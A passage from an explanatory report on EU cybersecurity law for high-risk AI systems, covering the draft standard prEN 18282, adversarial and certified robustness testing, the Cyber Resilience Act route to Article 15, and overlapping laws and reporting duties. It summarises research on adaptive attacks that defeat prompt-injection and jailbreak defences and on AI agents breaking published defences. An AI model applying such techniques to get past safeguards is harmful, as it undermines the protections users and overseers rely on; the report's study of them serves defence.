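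A non-governmental organisation also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about how these standards are developed. It said that the Commission had not done enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable, given that private bodies write the standards. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission does review the standards meaningfully, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

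### What the draft leaves out or allows

The most important limit of prEN 18282 is that it covers only security problems specific to AI. It does not cover passwords, unpatched servers or network traffic, although conventional security requirements still apply, according to its introduction. The draft has no normative references, so following it does not require following any other standard. It lists related standards in an informative annex, which is guidance and not binding.

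It makes sense to treat AI-specific security separately from ordinary computer security, because good standards for the latter already exist. But a provider might take complete documentation under prEN 18282 as proof that the whole system is secure. Article 15(5) also covers ordinary break-ins, so the provider needs separate evidence for the rest of the system.

CEN-CENELEC also state that nobody can eliminate every security risk and that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. A successful attack therefore does not by itself prove that a provider failed to follow the standard.

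A third concession, which may matter more, lets the provider use an alternative measure where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", provided it justifies this in the technical documentation. The stated reason is that security techniques are still developing and are more mature for some kinds of AI than for others. For example, a provider that licenses a language model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it on hostile inputs, but could instead filter the inputs and limit what the model is allowed to do.

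How much a provider must do depends on how strictly assessors read "reasonably attainable". A provider might call a technique unattainable because no one knows how to apply it to this kind of model, or because it would add 5% to the development budget. The public part of the draft doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Many providers of Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so nobody outside the company may read the justification before the system goes on sale.

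### Are the acceptance criteria objective?

According to the scope, there will be "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Article 15 lacks such criteria, and they would help the company that has blocked 980 of 1,000 manipulated applications decide whether to continue.

The "Acceptance criteria" clause fills only part of a page in DIN's edition. It begins on page 40, where the clause on red teaming and four headings on documentation also begin. There may be further criteria elsewhere, since clause 5 has a part called "Required outcomes" and clause 10 runs to more than ten pages. But part of a page is too little space to set numerical limits for products as different as credit scores and surgical robots, so the provider most likely has to set its own limits and justify them.

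Such criteria could still be objective in the sense that any two assessors can agree on whether a system has met a limit set in advance, though they may not agree that it was the right limit. For the choice of limit to be objective too, someone other than the provider would have to set it, or it would at least have to follow from a rule based on the harm an attack could do.

The draft's definitions also leave room for judgement. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes "significantly different and unwanted behaviour", but gives no numerical threshold for either. A visible sticker on a stop sign may not be a small perturbation, but it would still count as model evasion, which the draft defines more broadly as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

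The public evidence suggests that the draft gives assessors a good way to check whether a provider has been thorough, but it probably helps them much less in deciding whether the resulting system is secure enough. That decision depends on measurements, and machine-learning researchers have spent more than a decade working out how to measure robustness to adversarial examples.

### Searching for the worst case

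A security test has to measure how a model performs on the worst input an attacker could choose, rather than how often it is right on typical inputs, as ordinary testing does. The tester therefore has to decide first which changes to the input the attacker is allowed to make.

Suppose a dishonest officer using the credit-scoring system can choose any of 40 job titles, and can leave the applicant's income unchanged or overstate it by 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. That makes 40 × 11 = 440 versions of each application, which a computer can score in moments. If a rejected application is still rejected in all 440 versions, the company has proved that the officer can't get it approved by making these changes.

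For larger inputs, researchers write the same idea as a formula. The tester looks for the largest possible value of

L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers, and y is the correct answer. The model f receives x + δ, where δ (delta) is the attacker's change. L is the loss, a number that gets larger as the model's answer gets worse. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation bound, the largest size that the test allows. The worst-case loss is the largest loss within that bound. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model is right even after the worst allowed change.

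There are several ways to measure the size of a change. The maximum norm, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single number. The Euclidean norm, written ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A faint haze over a whole photograph has a small maximum norm but can have a large Euclidean norm, because so many small changes add up. A bright dot on one pixel has a larger maximum norm than the haze but can have a smaller Euclidean norm.

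Photographs are too large for the exhaustive check that works for loan applications. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Even if the attacker could only raise or lower each number by one brightness level, or leave it alone, there would be 3 to the power of 150,528 versions. Testers instead search by calculating which tiny change to each number would increase the loss fastest, making those changes, and repeating the process many times while staying within the bound.

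If the search finds an input that fools the model, the tester has proved that the model is vulnerable. If it finds nothing, there may be no such input, or the search may have missed it. If such a test gives a robust accuracy of 71%, the true figure is therefore 71% or lower.

Even the best of these figures is well below ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, in a test that usually allows each colour value in a picture to change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The best models classify nearly all unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

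Portail Qualité lists an international series of standards, ISO/IEC 24029, for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The series isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a provider that uses it gets evidence but no presumption of conformity.

### Attacks designed around the defence

A defence can look strong because it disrupts the tester's search for attacks. Suppose a provider rounds every brightness value to the nearest ten before the image reaches the model. Most tiny changes to the image then have no effect, so the tester's calculation finds no direction in which the loss increases, and the search stops. The model is still nearly as vulnerable as before, because an attacker who knows about the rounding can do the calculation without it and then check the result with the rounding switched on.

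An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradients that many attacks use. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its safety rules. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They used known techniques, such as automated trial and error and human testers, but put more effort into them than the original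 evaluators had.

Adaptive attacks used to require scarce experts, which gave ordinary systems some protection, but that protection is shrinking. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., 2025) measures whether AI agents can break published defences by themselves. The paper's agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. Models have improved much since early 2025, so the 13% figure is probably out of date.

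If none of 300 manipulated applications gets past the scoring model, a provider can be 95% confident that this kind of manipulation succeeds less than about 1% of the time. But this holds only if future attacks resemble the 300, and a real attacker will try something else once those stop working. A convincing test report would describe how much the testers knew about the defence, how long they had to redesign their attacks, and what they tried that failed. The draft's heading on attacker knowledge suggests that clause 11 covers what the testers knew. If it does not also require testers to adapt their attacks to the defence, a provider could pass with a defence that works only against standard attack tools.

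### Certified robustness

A certificate does not depend on how good a search is, because it is a mathematical proof that no change within the bound will alter the model's answer. The exhaustive check of 440 loan applications is a simple certificate. For large neural networks, the best-known method is randomised smoothing. Its standard form comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

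The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and lets the model classify them all. The answer that comes up most often is the final one. The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and its standard deviation σ (sigma) measures how strong it is. Let p be the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, with p greater than one half. The final answer then stays the same for every change whose Euclidean norm is less than

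R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the point for a given share.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud around the original image. A small change to the image shifts the cloud slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap and the vote can't change much. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies with the winning answer from the rest, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards it. The cloud's centre starts σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and until it reaches the boundary, more than half of the copies still give the winning answer.

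If brightness values range from 0 to 1, the noise has σ = 0.5, and the model gives the winning answer on 99% of the noisy copies, then p = 0.99 and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. R is therefore about 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16.

A change with a norm of 1.16 is very small for a photograph. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each number by about 0.003 (1.16 divided by the square root of 150,528). On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this is less than one brightness level, and nobody would see it.

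A sticker that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each of its 7,500 numbers by half the brightness range has a norm of 0.5 times the square root of 7,500, or about 43, which is 37 times the certified radius. For changes of that strength, the certificate covers one pixel but not two. To cover the whole sticker with p still at 0.99, σ would have to be nearly 19 times the full brightness range, and the model's input would be almost entirely noise.

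The probability p is also only an estimate. If 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies give the winning answer, a careful tester uses a lower value, about 0.987, to be 99.9% confident of not overstating p. This reduces R to about 1.1. Each image needs its own 10,000 runs, which is practical in a laboratory but difficult for a system that must react within a fraction of a second.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified up to a given radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% at a radius of 0.5 in 2019. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a second model to remove the noise before classification (*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*).

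A certificate with R = 1.16 proves that no attacker can change the smoothed system's answer for that image by altering the image by less than 1.16 in Euclidean distance, even with full knowledge of the model and unlimited computing power. Attack testing cannot prove this. The certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so the answer may still be wrong. It does not apply to other images, or to the same model running without the noise. It also doesn't cover changes that are easy to make but large in Euclidean distance, such as adding stickers, rotating the image or moving the camera. Researchers have developed separate certificates for stickers, but these assume a maximum sticker size.

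A certificate also doesn't protect against someone who poisons the training data or replaces the model. If a model learned from poisoned data that a yellow square means a speed limit, smoothing could certify that wrong answer. A provider that includes a certificate in its technical documentation should therefore state the norm, the radius, the share of test inputs certified at that radius, and which real attacks fall within it. In the example of the stop sign with a sticker, the provider should state that this certificate offers no protection.

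## When does meeting the Cyber Resilience Act satisfy Article 15?

The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves ordinary computer security to other rules. For many high-risk AI systems, those rules will be the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The CRA and the AI Act now both allow a high-risk system that meets the CRA to count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

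### Which products the CRA covers

The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. It also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designs and runs, if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions. For example, if a camera sends pictures to its manufacturer's server for recognition, the CRA covers both the camera and the server.

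Software that runs only on the seller's computers is usually outside the CRA. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, explains that for the CRA to apply, users must download, install or otherwise receive the product. If a seller installs its credit-scoring model on a bank's servers, the CRA applies. But it probably doesn't apply if the bank sends applications to the seller's website and gets scores back, even though the model and most of the possible attacks are the same.

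The CRA also excludes several kinds of product that have their own security rules, including medical devices, certified aviation equipment and vehicles. The manufacturer of a surgical robot therefore can't use the CRA to show that the robot meets Article 15.

### Requirements for the product and for its maker

Annex I of the CRA has two parts, the first of which covers the product itself. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and design it for a level of security appropriate to those risks. Where relevant to those risks, the product must go on sale with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must prevent unauthorised access, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, keep its essential functions available, record security-related activity and accept security updates.

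According to the Commission's guidance, manufacturers can't use their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs to decide how much risk to accept. Calculating the bank's expected losses in euros would therefore not be enough under the CRA either.

Part II covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must list the product's software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish information about those it has fixed, give outsiders a way to report new ones, and test the product regularly. Orrick notes that the manufacturer has to check whether new threats call for new tests, so repeating the same test at intervals is not enough.

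Security updates must normally be free and, where technically feasible, separate from updates that add functions. Separating the two is harder for an AI model than for ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a vulnerability by changing a few lines of code, but retraining a model to resist one attack may change its answers to thousands of harmless inputs.

The manufacturer must provide this support for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. The support period must reflect the expected period of use, so a product that customers normally keep for 12 years needs about 12 years of support. Article 15 requires consistent cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle, with no fixed end. If customers keep using a system after its support ends, it may fall below the level that Article 15 requires even though the manufacturer has not breached the CRA. Neither law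 specifies whether the system would still comply with Article 15.

### Three conditions

Article 12(1) of the CRA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), sets three conditions for a product that falls under the CRA and is also a high-risk AI system:

1. The product fulfils the requirements in Part I of Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes comply with Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity issued under the CRA demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

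If all three conditions hold, the system "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. In July 2026 the European Union added a matching rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3), which refers back to these conditions. According to Recital 19 of the amendment, the purpose was to make the rule more visible without changing the relationship between the two laws.

The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness. A face-recognition gate that fails to recognise one in three employees in low sunlight could fully meet the CRA and still breach Article 15. The rule does cover resistance to adversarial examples, which the AI Act treats as cybersecurity.

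The third condition presumably means that the declaration of conformity must cover Article 15 and the technical documentation must support it. Its wording is odd because it requires the declaration itself to demonstrate compliance. A declaration is a short signed document in which the manufacturer states that its product complies and takes responsibility for that. The evidence, for example that a model resists poisoned data, is in the technical documentation.

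The condition also makes the rule nearly circular, because a system is deemed to have the security that Article 15 requires only if it is shown to have that security.

### Does the rule make compliance easier?

One could argue that the third condition must be a formality, because legislators don't write rules that have no effect. Manufacturers would then only have to meet Annex I and include a single line about Article 15 in the declaration.

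The recitals make this hard to accept. Recital 77 of the AI Act and recital 51 of the CRA both call for the CRA risk assessment to consider AI-specific vulnerabilities "such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks" and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Recitals don't create duties by themselves, but these fit the wording of the third condition well.

A CRA assessment that ignores poisoning and adversarial examples therefore shouldn't qualify. An assessment that considers an attack and gives good reasons why no measure is needed could still qualify, because Article 15(5) requires AI-specific measures only "where appropriate".

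A manufacturer that follows only Annex I might overlook these attacks. The annex's integrity requirement would cover an intruder who alters the face data stored in a face-recognition gate. It fits less well when someone wears glasses printed with a pattern that makes the model misidentify the wearer as an employee, because the glasses alter nothing inside the system.

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities fits the glasses better. Read broadly, it could keep nearly all neural networks off the market, because researchers know that they are generally open to adversarial examples. But the CRA counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. A vulnerability to glasses that work at a real gate would qualify, but one that requires an attacker to change individual pixels in the camera's memory might not.

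A careful manufacturer could thus find the AI-specific attacks by following the CRA alone. The third condition matters most for careless manufacturers, who could miss them.

The articles and recitals also differ on partial compliance. Under the recitals, a system complies with Article 15 "in so far as" the declaration covers that article's requirements. This suggests that a provider could use the CRA for ordinary security and prove the AI-specific part separately. Article 12(1) and Article 42(3) contain no such words, so read literally they don't allow partial compliance. The difference probably matters little in practice, since the provider has to produce the AI-specific evidence either way.

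The rule mainly merges two procedures. A provider can use one risk assessment, one set of documents and often one check for both laws. This could save a small company months of paperwork, but it saves hardly any of the work of securing the model.

### Who carries out the check

As a rule, the AI Act's assessment procedure also covers the CRA requirements. For most uses in Annex III of the AI Act, including credit scoring, that procedure is internal control, in which the provider checks its own system. A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

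A product covered by a law in Section A of Annex I follows that law's procedure. Under the 2026 amendment, this applies even if the system also falls within Annex III.

Internal control could let a manufacturer avoid the outside checks that the CRA requires for some products on which other people's security depends, just because its product is also a high-risk AI system. Article 12(3) of the CRA closes this loophole for "important" and "critical" products.

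Important products are those listed in the CRA's Annex III, which is unrelated to the AI Act's Annex III. Class I includes password managers, operating systems, routers and biometric access readers, and class II includes firewalls. Critical products, such as smartcards, are listed in Annex IV. According to Orrick, products are classified only by their core functionality, so an exam-marking program doesn't become an important product just because it can also store passwords.

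If the AI Act subjects such a product to internal control, the CRA's procedures apply to the CRA requirements instead, and the provider checks everything else itself. A class I product needs an outside check unless the manufacturer has fully applied harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme. Class II and critical products always need an outside check or a certificate, and the Commission can make a certificate compulsory for critical products.

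The outside body can either examine the design and a specimen of the product, after which the manufacturer ensures that every unit matches, or assess the manufacturer's whole quality system for design, production and vulnerability handling.

### A face-recognition gate

Suppose a company sells networked gates for office buildings. Cameras compare everyone who approaches with a list of 4,000 employees, and the gate opens for those it recognises. It also alerts the guards if it recognises someone barred from the building. Nobody has to stop or show a badge, and the matching takes place on the company's server.

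This is remote biometric identification, which is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. If the gate only confirmed that the person holding a badge was its owner, it would be doing biometric verification, which the Act excludes from that category. Under the CRA, the gate and the server together are a product with digital elements. Its core function is biometric access control, which makes it an important product of class I.

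The company's risk assessment might start with someone breaking into the server and adding their own face to the list of employees. The CRA's requirements on access and integrity deal with this directly. But if the assessment stopped there, the company would fail the third condition. The assessment also has to cover the patterned glasses and the possibility that someone has poisoned the training data so that the model recognises anyone in a certain scarf as an employee.

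Asking for a badge whenever the match is uncertain would help against the glasses, but a pair that produces a confident match would still get the wearer through. The company would need to test the complete gate against attackers who know about the badge check and include the results in its technical documentation.

An attack can also threaten fundamental rights. For example, an attacker might make the gate misidentify an employee as a barred person, leading guards to detain the employee. An assessment that covers only intruders would miss this attack, because nobody has entered the building without permission.

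Who checks the gate depends on which standards the company follows. The table assumes that the company checks the gate itself whenever the law allows, and that it uses no common specifications or certification schemes.

| Follows all the AI Act standards? | Follows all the CRA standards? | Who checks the CRA requirements | Who checks the other AI Act requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Notified body under the AI Act | Notified body under the AI Act |
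| Yes | No | Notified body under the CRA | The company |
| Yes | Yes | The company | The company |

Only the first row can apply until prEN 18282 is finished. The company needs a notified body that qualifies under both laws, because the body can check the CRA requirements only if the authorities have also assessed its fitness for that task.

Such bodies may be hard to find. EU countries should have enough notified bodies for the CRA by the end of 2026, according to the European Commission's minutes, *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026). But participants warned in June that competition for these bodies could grow, partly because manufacturers of ordinary products may also want an outside check.

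In the case in the last row, a company could sell a biometric gate that no outsider has checked. This would mean relying heavily on prEN 18282, which probably leaves providers to set many of their own limits.

### The same gate, built in-house

Now suppose the bank's engineers build an identical gate for its headquarters. Under the AI Act, the bank is then the provider, even though it built the gate only for its own use. Article 15 applies in full, and without harmonised standards the bank needs a notified body.

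The CRA doesn't apply to the gate as a whole, because the bank doesn't supply it to anyone. The cameras and operating system that the bank bought are CRA products, so their manufacturers' documents provide evidence for those parts, but not for the bank's model or how its engineers connected everything.

The bank can't rely on Article 42(3), even if it voluntarily follows every requirement in Annex I, because the paragraph covers only systems within the CRA's scope. The bank can still use that work as ordinary evidence, but it has to prove compliance with Article 15 directly.

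### Nine days in December 2027

The AI Act's duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, and the CRA's main duties begin on 11 December. Article 12 of the CRA also applies only from 11 December, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. A company that launches a gate on 3 December must therefore meet Article 15 eight days before the CRA route is fully available. It is unclear whether the company could issue a valid CRA declaration early, so documenting compliance with Article 15 directly would be safer.

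The two laws' exemptions for older products differ more than their dates do. If the company sells its first gate on 1 December 2027, the AI Act exempts later units of the same model until the design changes significantly. The CRA applies to each unit of hardware separately, so a design from before December 2027 doesn't exempt units sold afterwards. A gate of that model sold in 2029 would have to meet the CRA but not Article 15. Its manufacturer would not need to meet the third condition, and the gate's protection against patterned glasses would depend on how broadly the manufacturer read Annex I.

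The CRA dates each version of standalone software from when the manufacturer first supplied it. Later downloads of that version don't count as new products.

### Standards, certificates and guidance

The first CRA standard came out on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of general principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its life. More than 30 standards are in preparation, many for particular kinds of product. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, had started the approval process for 17 of them.

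Under the CRA, as under the AI Act, a standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it. At the end of July, it had cited no CRA standards, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Commission is preparing a second request to the standards bodies, for products that are neither important nor critical. This group probably includes most high-risk AI software, such as the credit-scoring system.

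Even a full set of CRA standards would mainly help a provider meet the first two conditions. For the third, the provider would still need prEN 18282 or other evidence about AI-specific attacks. The two kinds of standard should complement each other, since each covers most of what the other omits.

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system is also presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The scheme must be cited in the Official Journal, and the presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers.

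That limit matters because under EUCC, the first such scheme, evaluators test a product against the security claims made for it. A certificate for the chip in the gate's camera might show that its encryption keys are hard to extract, but it would not be evidence about patterned glasses. The European Commission is also working out when an EUCC certificate should create a presumption of conformity with the CRA. Experts asked in June what would happen if the certificate were later withdrawn.

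In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act under which a new certification scheme would normally take 12 months to develop. A scheme designed for AI could make Article 42(2) much more useful, but the revision was still a proposal in June.

The European Commission's general guidance on the CRA, published in July 2026, is not binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance mentions the overlap with the AI Act but leaves the details to possible later guidance. The January 2026 version of the Commission's FAQs on the CRA covers nine other laws but not the AI Act, according to the contents list in Certifico's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

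The Commission and the AI Office have drafted questions and answers on how the two laws' security requirements, assessments and incident reports fit together, and as of June they aimed to adopt them by the end of 2026. These would be most useful if they settled what a declaration must contain to "demonstrate" the protection that Article 15 requires. Until then, a provider that wants to use the CRA route would be wise to include AI-specific attacks in its CRA risk assessment, mention Article 15 in the declaration, and state where the test results are.

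## Which other EU security laws apply, and who must be told of an attack?

The CRA and Article 15 of the AI Act put their security duties mainly on the company that makes a product. A bank that uses a credit-scoring model also has security duties, mostly under laws on how organisations run their computer systems and handle personal data. Safety laws for some products, such as medical devices and machines, also contain security rules. Most of these laws apply alongside the AI Act, so one attack can require several reports with different deadlines.

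### Organisations: NIS2 and DORA

NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and banking. Article 21 requires them to manage risks to the networks and information systems they use. The minimum measures include access control, backups, staff training and checks on suppliers. Directors must approve the measures and can be liable if the organisation breaches Article 21. Because NIS2 is a directive, each EU country writes it into national law, so the details vary.

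Suppose a power company buys a high-risk AI system that balances the load on its grid. Article 15 applies to the system's provider, while NIS2 requires the power company to protect its control-room network, remove the logins of former employees and plan how to keep the grid running if the AI system fails. NIS2 doesn't mention data poisoning or adversarial examples, but the company would find it hard to justify a risk analysis that left out a system controlling the grid.

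The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Where a sector-specific law has requirements at least equivalent to those in NIS2, its requirements apply instead, and DORA's first article identifies DORA as such a law. A bank therefore follows DORA's rules on risk management and incident reporting rather than those in NIS2, but DORA does not replace the AI Act.

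DORA fills the gap that Article 26 of the AI Act leaves when a provider's instructions don't mention access to the training data. Article 9 of DORA requires the bank to limit access to its data and systems to what people need for approved tasks. DORA also requires the bank to test its systems regularly, and supervisors select some banks for tests in which specialists imitate real attackers on live systems. Such a test would reveal a weakness in the scoring model only if it covered the model.

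DORA also indirectly affects the software company that sells the model. If the company provides a continuing service, such as regular retraining, its contract with the bank must cover data protection and help during an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank rights to inspect and audit the company. The bank can use these rights to ask how the company tests for poisoning, even if the instructions for use required by the AI Act are vague.

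### Personal data: the GDPR

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk to people. It applies to both the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and any "processor" that handles the data on the controller's behalf. The bank is the controller of its customers' loan records. The software company is normally a processor if it retrains the model on those records for the bank.

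The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data within its scope, whether or not an AI system is high-risk and regardless of when the system went on sale. It covers both the training set and the spreadsheet that an analyst exports from it. If an attacker can recover borrowers' records from the model, Article 32 may also require the bank to protect the model as a store of personal data.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, apart from specific rules on using personal data for purposes such as correcting bias. DORA doesn't displace the GDPR either. But the GDPR protects people by regulating how their personal data is handled, so it does little about attacks that involve no personal data, such as putting stickers on road signs to mislead an AI system.

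### Products: medical devices and machinery

The EU's two medical-device regulations, (EU) 2017/745 and 2017/746, require manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. Manufacturers must also specify the minimum security measures that a hospital needs to run the software as intended. For an AI system that looks for tumours in X-rays, these could include a separate network and individual logins.

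Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I of the AI Act, so Article 15 will apply directly to high-risk ones from August 2028. It adds an explicit duty to deal with AI-specific attacks, such as an altered scan that makes the system miss a tumour. The general safety requirements in the device regulations could cover the same attack, but they don't mention it.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-relevant software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and machines must keep evidence of interference with that software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. These rules clearly apply if someone changes the speed limit stored in a robot arm. It is less clear that they cover a patterned jacket that hides a worker from the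 robot's camera. The jacket doesn't corrupt any software, but it could still be a foreseeable malicious attempt.

Unlike medical devices, machines with digital elements are also subject to the CRA. Their manufacturers can use CRA evidence to help show compliance with the machinery rules on protection against corruption and on control systems, but they must show how that evidence relates to those rules.

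### Two ways to reduce duplication

The European Union's July 2026 amendment uses two methods to reduce overlap between the AI Act and product law. Article 2(13) keeps a product under the AI Act but lets the Commission limit particular duties. It covers only high-risk systems under Article 6(1), the product route, so it doesn't apply to a credit-scoring model.

The Commission can limit a duty only if a Section A law protects people at least as well as that duty does. It must specify which systems and duties each limit covers, and under what conditions. The limits can affect Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. They can't remove the deployer's duties under Article 26 or the provider's duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents under Articles 72 and 73.

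Article 17 on quality management is a likely candidate for limits, because makers of medical devices already need a quality management system. Article 15(5) is harder to limit. A general requirement for state-of-the-art information security might protect as well as Article 15(5) if standards and assessors apply it to poisoned data and adversarial examples, but it would protect less if they check only passwords and encryption. The Commission's decisions are due by 2 August 2027, a year before the product rules apply.

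The amendment goes further for machinery, moving the whole sector from Section A to Section B, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can veto. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as relocating the protection rather than dropping it.

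The new rules must reflect the relevant requirements of Articles 8 to 15 and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's harmonised standards and get the same kind of presumption of conformity.

The official reason for the transfer, given in recital 42 of the amendment, is that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps". A company that builds packaging robots, for example, would have to read two laws on risk assessment, technical documentation and control systems, and make sure that whatever it did to comply with one was also acceptable under the other. With a single set of rules, engineers who know machines could decide what a secure AI component needs, and the company would deal with authorities it already knows.

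The best argument against the amendment is in its own Recital 37, where the European Union says the AI Act addresses AI-specific risks, including attacks by third parties, and complements product law "without duplicating" it. On this view, companies needed to coordinate their paperwork better, and the AI Act already allowed them to combine risk assessments and quality systems.

The transfer also carries some risk, because the Commission has not yet written the requirements that will replace Article 15 for machines, and the word "relevant" gives it some freedom over what to include. The list of duties to carry over omits Article 25(4), on agreements with suppliers, and Article 26, on deployers. A factory that uses an AI-guided robot may therefore have fewer AI-specific duties than a hospital that uses an AI-guided scanner.

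The procedures overlapped, but the security requirements duplicated each other much less. The transfer will give machine builders a simpler law with similar protection if the delegated acts name AI-specific attacks and require tests against them, but it will have weakened security if the acts only repeat the general rule on corruption. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, but the July amendment left them in Section A.

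### Five reporting duties

The five main laws set different triggers and deadlines for reporting. In the table, CSIRT stands for computer security incident response team, a national body that helps organisations deal with attacks. ENISA is the EU Agency for Cybersecurity. Vehicle makers have separate reporting duties under R155.

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
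| AI Act, Article 73 | An incident or malfunction of a high-risk AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days after awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
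| CRA, Article 14 | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer | CSIRT and ENISA, through one platform | Warning within 24 hours of awareness and fuller report within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability, or one month after the fuller report for an incident |
| NIS2, Article 23 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others | Organisation covered by NIS2 | CSIRT or other national authority | Warning within 24 hours of awareness, fuller report within 72 hours, final report a month after that |
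| DORA, Article 19 | A major incident affecting computer systems | Financial firm | Financial supervisor | First report within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, normally no later than 24 hours after awareness; next report within 72 hours of the first; final report within a month of the latest interim report |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible |

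The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that the deadlines are "only superficially similar". One important difference is that an incident can be reportable under NIS2 because it could cause serious damage, while the AI Act requires a report only if the incident has led to one of the listed harms. If a power company discovers a poisoned model before using it, the attack may require a report under NIS2 but not under the AI Act.

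According to the law firm Freshfields, the CRA requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's laboratory demonstration would not be enough.

The laws also differ on whether the people affected must be told about an attack. Under the GDPR, the controller must normally tell people whose data is involved if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. Under DORA, a financial firm must tell clients about a major incident that affects their financial interests. Article 73 of the AI Act does not require anyone to notify people wrongly rejected by a compromised system.

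The 2026 amendment did not expressly postpone Article 73, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Reports about credit-scoring systems therefore seem unlikely to be compulsory before 2 December 2027. Even after that date, older systems that remain exempt from the high-risk rules would not require reports.

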